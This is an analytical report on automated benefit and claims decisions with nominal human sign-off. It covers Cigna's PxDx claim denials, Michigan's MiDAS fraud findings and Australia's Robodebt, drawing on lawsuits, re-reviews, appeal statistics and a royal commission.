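Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for "certain routine screenings", and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller statement to InsuranceNewsNet, Cigna said PxDx covers common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that CMS and other insurers have long used similar processes.

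PxDx compares codes with a list according to a fixed rule, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a far simpler one than nH Predict. Cigna (2025) again denied that it is an algorithm in its formal answer to the main lawsuit. The comparison with CMS is only partly right. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid's system automatically stops payment on wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna admitted in its answer to the lawsuit that it has used PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

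The system also covers more than routine screenings. Randall Rentsch, one of the people suing Cigna, says the company refused to pay for four spinal injections for a pinched nerve. Cigna denies sending the first of the denial letters he describes.

The same list can speed up approvals and produce denials, so Cigna's explanation may be true but incomplete. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that the explanation made little sense because Cigna had already been paying these claims. The number of claims PxDx approves and the number it sends to doctors would show which effect is larger, but ProPublica could not establish either.

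Cigna gave its most detailed account of the doctors' work in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It did not list the patient's medical record. Cigna and its critics therefore disagree less about what the doctors looked at than about whether it was enough.

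### Does a matching rule need a doctor?

The doctors arguably did not need long to sign each denial. The medical judgment happens when someone lists which diagnoses justify a test. Applying the list is clerical work, and a doctor who does it 3,000 times a day adds nothing.

Signing in batches could also make the average time per claim misleading. Suppose a batch contains 50 claims for the same test, all with the same diagnosis code. A doctor who spends one minute thinking about that combination has considered all 50 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. It is unclear whether Cigna sorted its batches this way.

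But this works only if the codes contain everything that matters. A busy office may enter a vague code for a patient with a specific problem, or a patient may be a legitimate exception to the rule. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test not medically necessary. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. By that reasoning, Cigna would never pay for the first test that finds a deficiency. An independent doctor ruled for van Terheyden seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

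The second Cigna doctor cited Van Terheyden's records and still refused, so the case does not show that reading the file would have been enough. Similarly, the medical director in the 2019 federal sample refused an MRI scan by applying the insurer's own rule. Reviewers must be free to depart from a bad rule to correct it.

Signing time is therefore strong evidence that almost nobody read the files, evidence that no reversal rate could provide. It is weak evidence about whether the denials were wrong, because if the list is sound, most of the 300,000 may have been correct.

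The override rate, meaning the share of claims flagged by PxDx that medical directors paid anyway, would help show whether they exercised any judgment, however quickly. If they paid none, their signatures were a formality. ProPublica's figures can't be used to calculate this rate because Cigna's scorecards count only denials, according to former Cigna doctors.

### The promise of individual review

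Cigna may have promised that a doctor would review claims, even if a matching rule doesn't need one. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), by the plaintiffs' lawyers Danas, Clarkson, Ozari and colleagues, Cigna's policies state that decisions on medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". The complaint also cites California insurance regulations, which require a "thorough, fair, and objective" investigation of each claim. Another California law allows only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

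Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the program said some executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it.

Muney responds that reviewing each claim by hand would require many more doctors and make health care more expensive. That is a good reason not to promise individual review of a $350 test, but it doesn't excuse Cigna for breaking that promise if it has already made one.

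Cigna could have avoided much of the problem by writing the list into its plans as a fixed limit on coverage, for example by paying for vitamin D tests only with certain diagnoses. Software could then apply the limit without any medical judgment. Because Cigna called these denials medical, it had to have a doctor make them. The label helps patients somewhat, because a denial based on medical judgment usually qualifies for independent review, which is how van Terheyden won.

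### The lawsuits

Six members of employer health plans that Cigna administers are the plaintiffs in the main case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, which began in July 2023. They claimed that Cigna owed them benefits, violated its duties under ERISA (the federal law on employer benefit plans), and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on March 31, 2025, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

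Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not challenge PxDx because it had not handled their claims. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that Cigna's records contained no such letters for these three. Cigna said it denied Kisting-Leung's ultrasound claims because her plan didn't cover them. It had closed another woman's claim after requesting medical records and not receiving them. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often hides its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence.

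Three of the six people who came forward as examples were therefore wrong about how Cigna had refused their claims. This doesn't discredit the other three, but it shows that patients can infer little from a refusal about who or what made the decision.

Judge Drozd also dismissed all six claims for benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. As in the UnitedHealth case, the remaining claims are mostly about how the insurer made its decisions, and the plaintiffs may not have to prove that any denial was wrong.

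Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge found that Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm may make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button", contradicts the plan's wording. He held that this reading would be unreasonable even under the most lenient standard courts apply to plan administrators. He also reasoned that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

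This goes further than the Minnesota court has in the UnitedHealth case, where no judge has yet decided whether a nominal review satisfies a promise that clinicians will decide. But Judge Drozd had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that the 1.2-second figure is correct or that PxDx made the decisions.

The state-law claim also fared better than those in Minnesota. Federal Medicare Advantage standards displace most state law, but ERISA preserves state laws that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd held that California's rule on who may refuse care is such a law. He reasoned that it prevents insurers from selling a cheaper policy under which someone other than a health professional decides what is medically necessary.

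The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. By August 2026 only two remained: Rentsch, whose state-law claim the judge had dismissed as too late, and Samantha Dababneh, whose vitamin D test Cigna had refused to pay for.

A parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in federal court in Connecticut in November 2023. According to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), Cigna asked the court to dismiss this case too, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" article. Lawyers in the two cases are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case.

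In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties to the California case agreed that, if the judge approves, the plaintiffs would ask by October 29, 2026, to represent other Cigna members. They had originally planned to ask in August. Cigna's response is due on January 11, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on March 15. The most recent trial date was November 30, 2027.

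### Why appeals reveal so little here

Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals against the 300,000 denials. Even if Cigna reversed all 15,000, and every reversal corrected an error, the reversals would show that 5 percent of the denials were wrong but not whether the other 95 percent were correct.

Appealing a small bill is rarely worth the effort. Van Terheyden, a physician, needed two rounds of appeal to recover $350. Howrigon said that insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check". Many patients have no bill to appeal. Cigna said in a court filing that most of its contracts with in-network doctors prevent them from charging patients for what it refuses to cover. The doctor or laboratory then loses the money and has to decide whether a few hundred dollars is worth the staff time to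 appeal.

The best public data on such appeals come from the ACA Marketplace. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal Marketplace site, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld 66 percent of those appealed, for a reversal rate of 34 percent. This rate covers bills for care already given, unlike the 43 percent rate for Marketplace prior authorization.

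For every million denials, patients filed about 3,100 appeals and won roughly 1,000 of them. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.1 to 99.8 percent. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* put the reversal rate a year earlier at 44 percent. With so few appeals, a small change in who appeals could explain the ten-point drop.

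These figures are also a poor guide to PxDx. Medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons Marketplace insurers gave for denials, and the data do not show which kinds of denial people appealed. They also leave out employer plans like those in the lawsuit. The complaint uses older Marketplace data to allege that about 0.2 percent of Cigna's policyholders appeal. Cigna's own estimate is more relevant because it is specific to PxDx, and it is 25 times as high.

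Even fewer denials go to independent review. Marketplace patients sought it for at least 5,881 denials in 2024, about one in 14,500. KFF could not calculate how many they won because CMS withholds small counts. State regulators such as California's also arrange independent reviews, but usually for people who have already appealed to their insurer and lost. A high success rate among them would be a good reason to distrust the insurer's own appeals, but weak evidence about the original denials. Even if all 5,881 Marketplace denials had been overturned, they would be less than 0.01 percent of the total.

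Under PxDx, an appeal may also be the first time anyone reads the patient's file. Cigna says its medical directors can and would overturn a denial if sent information showing that the test was necessary. A reversal then means that the list was wrong for that patient or that the doctor's office chose the wrong code. It doesn't show that the person who signed the denial misjudged the evidence, because that person never saw it.

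Cigna's reversal rate could fall without any improvement in review. If Cigna improved the PxDx list, fewer of its denials would be wrong and fewer appeals would succeed, even if doctors still signed the denials without reading any files.

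## Did staff involvement reduce errors in Michigan's unemployment fraud system?

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software helped Michigan's unemployment agency accuse about 50,000 people of fraud. The agency later re-examined the findings that nobody had appealed, whereas outside experts have reviewed only a small sample of unappealed Medicare Advantage denials. The agency separated the cases the computer had decided from those in which staff had taken part, so the results offer a rare test of whether staff involvement reduced errors.

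### From a data match to a seized tax refund

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost about $47 million and went live on October 1, 2013. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". This recommendation is documented in a federal lawsuit named after Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the accused. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* gives the fullest public account of how the system worked.

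Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment through an intentional and material misstatement or omission. MiDAS flagged a possible case whenever an employer reported wages for a quarter in which the claimant had drawn benefits.

The questionnaire that followed asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they felt entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, was found to have committed fraud, even if they had denied intent.

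Claimants who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail also received a finding of intentional misrepresentation. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, reviewed a set of intentional misrepresentation cases and found that most resulted from a failure to reply in time. MiDAS could not determine a claimant's intent.

The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty and interest of 1 percent a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times if it was more. The agency told Cahoo to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS requested the person's state and federal tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

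### How averaging made honest claimants look dishonest

The agency asked employers to list a worker's earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total by 13 and treated the result as the worker's pay for each week, a shortcut that Australia's Robodebt also used.

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports only the quarterly total, which the software averages over all 13 weeks. She therefore appears to have earned $500 a week, or $4,000 during the eight weeks when she had no job. If her benefit was $300 a week, the agency demands $2,400 back plus a $9,600 penalty.

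Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency later claimed he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, which is his total divided by 13.

Averaging is a reasonable way to pick cases for investigation. A caseworker who sees $500 recorded for every week can ask for the payslips. Judge David Lawson, who heard the Cahoo case, accepted this use, but he wrote that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged earnings is neither fair nor impartial.

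### What the agency found when it looked again

In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the software issue fraud findings. In late 2016 it announced the results of its first re-review, which covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the fraud findings were wrong in 20,965 of those cases.

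Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then called for a review of every case, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported. In February 2017 the agency settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a lawsuit over its automated findings, and agreed to continue the re-review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave partial results for the cases with some staff involvement. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final figures that August.

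| Results announced | Who handled the original case | Cases re-reviewed | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In May the agency had said that about 28,000 cases involved staff, but it never gave a final result for a group of that size. The closest figure is the 44 percent for the 22,589 cases that went to an investigator. The agency did not explain why the group had shrunk. It may have moved some cases to the group decided by computer and removed others that people had appealed.

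The 93 percent figure covers only the first batch, though it became the best known and summaries, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, still give it as the error rate of the whole system. If that batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency overturned about 74 percent of the remaining computer decisions. Across both groups, the agency overturned 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

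The agency said that in most of the overturned fraud findings, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They no longer owed the penalty, but they might still have had to repay the benefits.

### Did the staff make the difference?

In the final figures, the error rate was 85 percent without an investigator and 44 percent with one. The share of the software's mistakes that staff caught could be much larger than the roughly one half these rates suggest, or close to zero, because the re-review covered only the findings that the agency issued, not the accusations that staff considered and dropped.

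If both groups had started out equally bad, with 85 of every 100 proposed accusations wrong, investigators would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 wrong ones to get the error rate among issued findings down to 44 percent. That would have left 12 wrong and 15 right. Such review would have been excellent, but to end up with 22,589 findings, investigators would also have had to close about 62,000 other cases without an accusation, almost as many as the agency re-examined in total. That is more than 130 every working day for 22 months, at an agency that had just laid off many of its investigators. When the agency announced the results, it did not say how many cases staff had closed.

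A difference in case mix is a simpler explanation. The re-review examiners overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond. Suppose they also overturned a quarter of all other findings, whoever had made them. If 80 percent of the computer's findings and 25 percent of the investigators' findings rested on silence, the examiners would have overturned 85 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second. This gap would arise even if the investigators caught no errors, because claimants had replied in a larger share of their cases. The 80 and 25 percent shares are invented, but the true shares should be in the agency's records.

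The reasons for the reversals also show how little freedom staff had. Among the cases with staff involvement that the agency had re-reviewed by May 2017, 72 percent of the reversals involved averaged wages. The Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so examiners reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had no proof.

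Excluding those cases, the examiners overturned about 1,900 of the 14,454 findings, or 13 percent. Most of the staff's errors therefore came from a calculation that the agency had approved. A careful employee who followed the policy would have made the same mistake as the software. In 15 percent of the reversals, examiners reached the claimant and learned something new, so a phone call before the accusation might have prevented those errors. In another 5 percent, there had been no overpayment, which someone checking the payments should have noticed.

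"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. At each stage, MiDAS logged the name of the employee who moved the case forward, or the word "batch" if the software did. An employee might have decided the whole case or only clicked a button to record that no questionnaire had come back. Employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, which were fixed if-then rules that led from a claimant's answers to a result.

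The agency's own estimates of the computer's role differ widely. During the Zynda litigation, it estimated that only about 14.8 percent of the findings might have resulted from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". In August 2017, it classed 64 percent of the cases it had re-reviewed as resolved by computer. Either the first figure uses a much narrower definition, or one of the two is wrong.

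Hyon Pak's case shows why the definition matters. On December 29, 2014, an employee entered Pak's old questionnaire answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, according to the log, "batch" moved the cases from awaiting a decision to closed, and the agency issued four fraud findings that day. An employee later swore that she had decided Pak's claims herself, based on the information she "would have had at the time". Judge Lawson attributed the findings to MiDAS. Without the log, the employees' statements would have made Pak's case look like human review.

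Staff also worked from incomplete files. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation published by Government Technology, reports that MiDAS could not read some scanned documents and had lost or garbled records from the system it replaced. Nathan Gazza had faxed his form to the agency, but it went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, so an investigator who looked only at the MiDAS screen would not have seen it either. A judge reversed the fraud finding in January 2015.

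### The agency as its own judge

The agency that made the accusations also decided which ones to withdraw, and it had a financial reason to uphold them. The state fund that receives unemployment penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and lawmakers had just taken $10 million from it to balance the budget. But by 2017 the agency also had reasons to withdraw accusations, because it had a lawsuit to settle and federal officials were demanding changes.

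Some evidence suggests that the examiners upheld too many fraud findings. Michelle Davison still had to file a late appeal after the agency re-reviewed her case, and she won the appeal in May 2017. Carmelita Colvin believed she had been laid off, but her employer had reported that she quit. An administrative judge dismissed the fraud charge against her in early 2020, after the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts. That year, the University of Michigan's workers' rights clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people whom MiDAS had charged. The re-review had left 18,856 findings in place.

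Two successful claimants don't establish an error rate for those 18,856 findings. The examiners' decisions don't either, because no outsider checked them. The 44 percent could therefore be too low. It could also overstate how many claimants were innocent, because many reversals meant only that the agency lacked weekly wage records.

John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a lawyer for claimants, doubted that staff review was real even after the software stopped deciding cases. In Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*, he said in 2016 that in dozens of hearings the employee who had signed the finding admitted to seeing no basis for fraud. His clients are people who contested their findings, so his account doesn't show how common this was. But it is more direct evidence that review was nominal than any reversal rate, because it describes what the signers themselves admitted.

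Staff helped end the errors by warning about the system, not by reviewing cases. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud but was ignored. According to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, eventually ordered the automated findings shut off because employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Employees who could see many cases together noticed a problem that was hard to see in a single file.

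### Why so few people appealed

Michigan's Auditor General published the appeal results in February 2016. Administrative law judges had affirmed 8 percent of the fraud findings that came before them (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). They reversed, modified or dismissed the others, or sent them back to the agency.

The match between the 92 percent that judges did not affirm and the 93 percent overturned in the first re-review is partly coincidence, so it is weaker independent confirmation than it appears. Judges heard staff decisions as well as automated ones, and the final re-review overturned 85 percent of the automated findings. A case that a judge sent back may also have ended in another fraud finding. Judges affirmed only 21 percent of the agency's decisions in disputes that did not involve fraud, so the agency was losing most appeals of every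 kind.

The re-review covered people who had not appealed, whose cases are missing from appeal statistics. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so the appeal rate was about 7.3 percent. If judges ruled against the agency in 92 percent of the appealed cases and were always correct, those numbers alone would show only that between 6.7 and 99.4 percent of all the findings were wrong. The re-review narrows this range to about 72 percent, if the agency's examiners were also right about the cases nobody had appealed.

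On these assumptions, people appealed about 9 percent of the wrong findings and 2 percent of the right ones. Medicare Advantage had similar appeal and reversal rates in 2019, but outside experts judged 13 percent of its denials wrong, less than a fifth of the share in Michigan.

Many of the accused did not appeal because they did not know that they could, or even that the agency had accused them. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent people who had chosen paperless contact a generic email that did not mention fraud. Most people checked that account only while receiving benefits, but the software searched up to six years back, so it often sent questionnaires to people who had found work long before. It sent letters to the last address on file and kept using that address after mail came back undelivered.

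Those who did receive the papers had trouble understanding them. MiDAS sent one notice about the overpayment and another about fraud, with the same title and form number but often different case numbers. The agency did not say in the fraud notice why it believed the person had lied, and it did not mention that someone with a good excuse could appeal late. In an April 2016 audit, the Auditor General classed the failure to gather evidence and explain the accusations as a "material condition", the office's most serious category.

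Auditors found that the agency left about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls unanswered during one month in 2014. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the fraud accusation only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. By the time he reached someone at the agency, the 30-day appeal period had passed. A law clinic later won his case before a judge, but he had already declared bankruptcy.

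Bad notices do not explain every missed appeal. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. But someone who ignored an email that didn't mention fraud had not accepted the accusation. The software treated a failure to respond as proof of intent, and the finding became final once the appeal deadline passed. When the agency re-examined the findings that nobody had appealed, it withdrew 70 percent of them.

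### The lawsuits and the system's replacement

The Cahoo plaintiffs sued the contractors and several agency officials, and asked to represent everyone whose fraud finding had involved MiDAS. Judge Lawson saw strong evidence that the system's procedures fell short of basic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing, but he refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. The plaintiffs had by then stopped claiming that hardly anyone reviewed the findings, and argued instead that the review was cursory. Even slight staff involvement therefore made it harder for the accused to sue together.

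The federal appeals court ruled for the two remaining agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* in June 2023. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their own cases violated clearly established law. The decision protects the supervisors from paying damages, but the court did not rule that MiDAS was lawful.

Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for violations of their rights under Michigan's constitution. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money, which comes to less than $6,700 each on average. A 2019 ruling in the case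 had reduced the number who qualified, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2022).

Michigan kept using MiDAS after 2015 with staff making the fraud findings, but the software still made errors. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later Auditor General audit, covering 20 months, found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time and might have missed $840 million. Auditors blamed faulty programming. Reversal rates would not have revealed this error, because claimants have no reason to appeal a penalty that is too low.

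The agency replaced MiDAS with a system called MiUI on November 9, 2026. Officials want to automate routine work so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). Changes to state law in July had already altered how people appeal and how they ask to be excused from repaying benefits (The Alpena News, *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law*, 2026). Fraud accusations should still go to staff, because the agency agreed in the 2017 settlement not to issue them without human review.

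## Why did tribunal rulings not stop Robodebt?

From 2016, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) repeatedly ruled that dividing a person's yearly income into equal fortnights could not prove a welfare debt. The government lost most of these cases but kept using the calculation until November 2019. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency shut off its automated fraud findings after employees warned the director about them.

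A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, investigated how this happened. Commissioner Catherine Holmes heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) condenses most of her chapters.

### What the scheme took away from staff

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, mostly under the name Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy. Before Robodebt, Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with tax records and selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Human Services could claim a debt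 only after these checks.

In 2015 the cabinet approved a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. Human Services planned to do it by cutting most of the officers' work. If a recipient didn't answer a letter about a discrepancy, or only confirmed online that the yearly total was right, the system, like Michigan's, averaged that total over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. The system could also add a 10 percent penalty to the resulting debt.

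The Human Services website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, yet the scheme went back about five years. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of 2,600 recipients did not respond.

After the online system launched fully in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

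Having people in the process did not fix it. From July 2015, while the online system was still being developed, staff ran the scheme by hand and also averaged the tax figure when a recipient did not respond. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In January 2017, a whistle-blower reported that officers were "not allowed to check" the system's results against evidence people had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

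Human Services called the whistle-blower's claims incorrect, but the minister, Alan Tudge, soon required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. An employee who applied the averaging rule got the same answer as the software, as Michigan's staff did when they followed the agency's logic trees. Over the next three financial years, Human Services still used averaging for 52 to 66 percent of debts.

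### The cases that reached the tribunal

An internal reviewer at Human Services who had the same tax total and policy, and no payslips, could hardly reach a different figure. The next step was the first tier of the AAT, where a member from outside the department decided the case afresh.

According to The Canberra Times, the Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because it relied on averaging, and 114 in which the tribunal accepted averaging. Members rejected averaging in 79 percent of these cases. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Government Services Minister Bill Shorten put the number of rejections at 424, which barely changes the rate.

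The 79 percent reversal rate understates how often the debts lacked a legal basis, although some of the people did owe money. Holmes found that the members who accepted averaging had not considered the laws that might make it unlawful. The Federal Court later declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. That applies to the 114 cases as much as the 431, unless there was other evidence of steady earnings. The 2019 Medicare Advantage reversal rate, by contrast, greatly overstated the problem in that program.

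Very few recipients reached the tribunal. The 545 cases amount to about one for every 700 of the roughly 381,000 people the government later refunded. Many recipients could not have prepared an appeal, because the notices did not explain how Human Services had calculated the debt. Based only on the number of appeals and their results, the share of wrong debts could have been anywhere from 0.1 percent to almost 100 percent.

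The tribunal's reasons were much more informative than its reversal rate. When an insurer reverses a nursing facility denial, it usually decides only whether one patient qualified. But when a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the reasoning applied to everyone whose income Human Services had averaged. One such ruling, if correct, would show that the scheme was unlawful, even if nobody else had appealed.

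Public statistics made this harder to see because they combined all Centrelink debts. Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported in 2017 that, of 2,699 appeals lodged since March 2016, the tribunal had set aside 960 decisions and varied 132, a combined 40 percent. That is about half the rate for averaged debts. The total probably included undecided appeals, and members could also set a debt aside because repaying it would cause severe hardship, so nobody could have found the problem with averaging from that figure.

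### How the government lost in private

Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney, had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years. On March 8, 2017, he ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. He also found that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, according to the Goulburn Post. He ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

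ABC News (2023) reported that the cabinet declined to renew Carney's appointment in September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling. Holmes did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny of Robodebt.

The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. It would have published a second-tier decision, but only the government had a reason to appeal, because the recipients' debts had been cancelled. The government did not appeal Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed. An American insurer can likewise keep a weak denial from reaching an independent reviewer by reversing it first.

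Human Services carried out the tribunal's orders case by case, getting better evidence about each person's income. But it kept sending the same letter to other recipients. An appeal could therefore correct one person's debt while the number of wrong debts kept growing.

The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Under an agreement between the departments, Human Services had to refer any decision that involved a significant legal error or was likely to attract media attention. Holmes concluded that the rulings on averaging met these tests, but Human Services did not refer one until mid-2018.

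Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch at Human Services, told the Commission she had not read Carney's March 2017 ruling. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, too many for a branch of 400 people to read (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions a year per employee. The volume also does not explain why she missed this ruling, because Human Services had summarized the Robodebt rulings separately. Bundy sent the summaries to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017, and the May version included the March ruling and noted that there were no grounds for appeal.

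Internal emails also show that staff were paying attention to the rulings. The Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) lists as an exhibit an email about a third debt that the tribunal had set aside, with "now there's a fourth!" in the subject line. In another email, a colleague of Bundy's worried that not appealing a ruling that reduced a debt to zero would "open up Pandora's box".

Human Services could have appealed any ruling it thought was wrong, and Bundy agreed that not appealing Carney's amounted to admitting it was right. The department could fairly have said that a first-tier ruling settled only one person's case, and that some members had accepted averaging. But the judge who approved the later class action settlement thought the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or taking the question to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*,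 a guide for government agencies, quotes the judge's comments as a lesson.

Almost 100,000 people already had averaged debts six weeks before Carney's first ruling, so he was too optimistic when he told ABC News that there might have been only a few hundred victims if Human Services had acted on his decisions. Stopping in March 2017 might still have spared about a quarter of a million people, if we subtract those debts from the 381,000 refunds and allow for the people whom staff had already billed by hand. Acting on the first rulings in 2016 would have spared more.

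### What officials said the changed debts proved

About 80 percent of the letters that Human Services sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the rest a "20 percent error rate". Human Services was partly right to deny this, because the letters asked people to explain a discrepancy, and a good explanation showed only that the discrepancy was not a debt.

The argument also drew attention away from the 80 percent. By January 2017, 76 percent of the people the online system had dealt with had averaged debts, so nearly all the debts must have relied on averaging. When Human Services compared averaged debts with amounts calculated by hand in 2014, just over 95 percent differed. If the same was true in 2016, about 72 of every 100 letters led to a debt of the wrong amount. This estimate combines figures for different groups of people, and some of the differences may have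 been small, but it suggests that the critics' 20 percent was far too low an estimate of how often Robodebt got a debt wrong.

Under the next version of the online system, the share of letter recipients who ended up without a debt rose to about 48 percent. The figure alone cannot show whether this happened because the new version made it easier to respond or because the department was writing to more people who owed nothing.

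Musolino gave the official defense most clearly in March 2018. Renée Leon, who had taken over as head of Human Services, had heard about one of Carney's rulings and asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no, because Human Services had based its decision on the information it had at the time. According to Leon, Musolino later told her that a decision-maker could rely on the best evidence available and that people had been given the chance to update their information.

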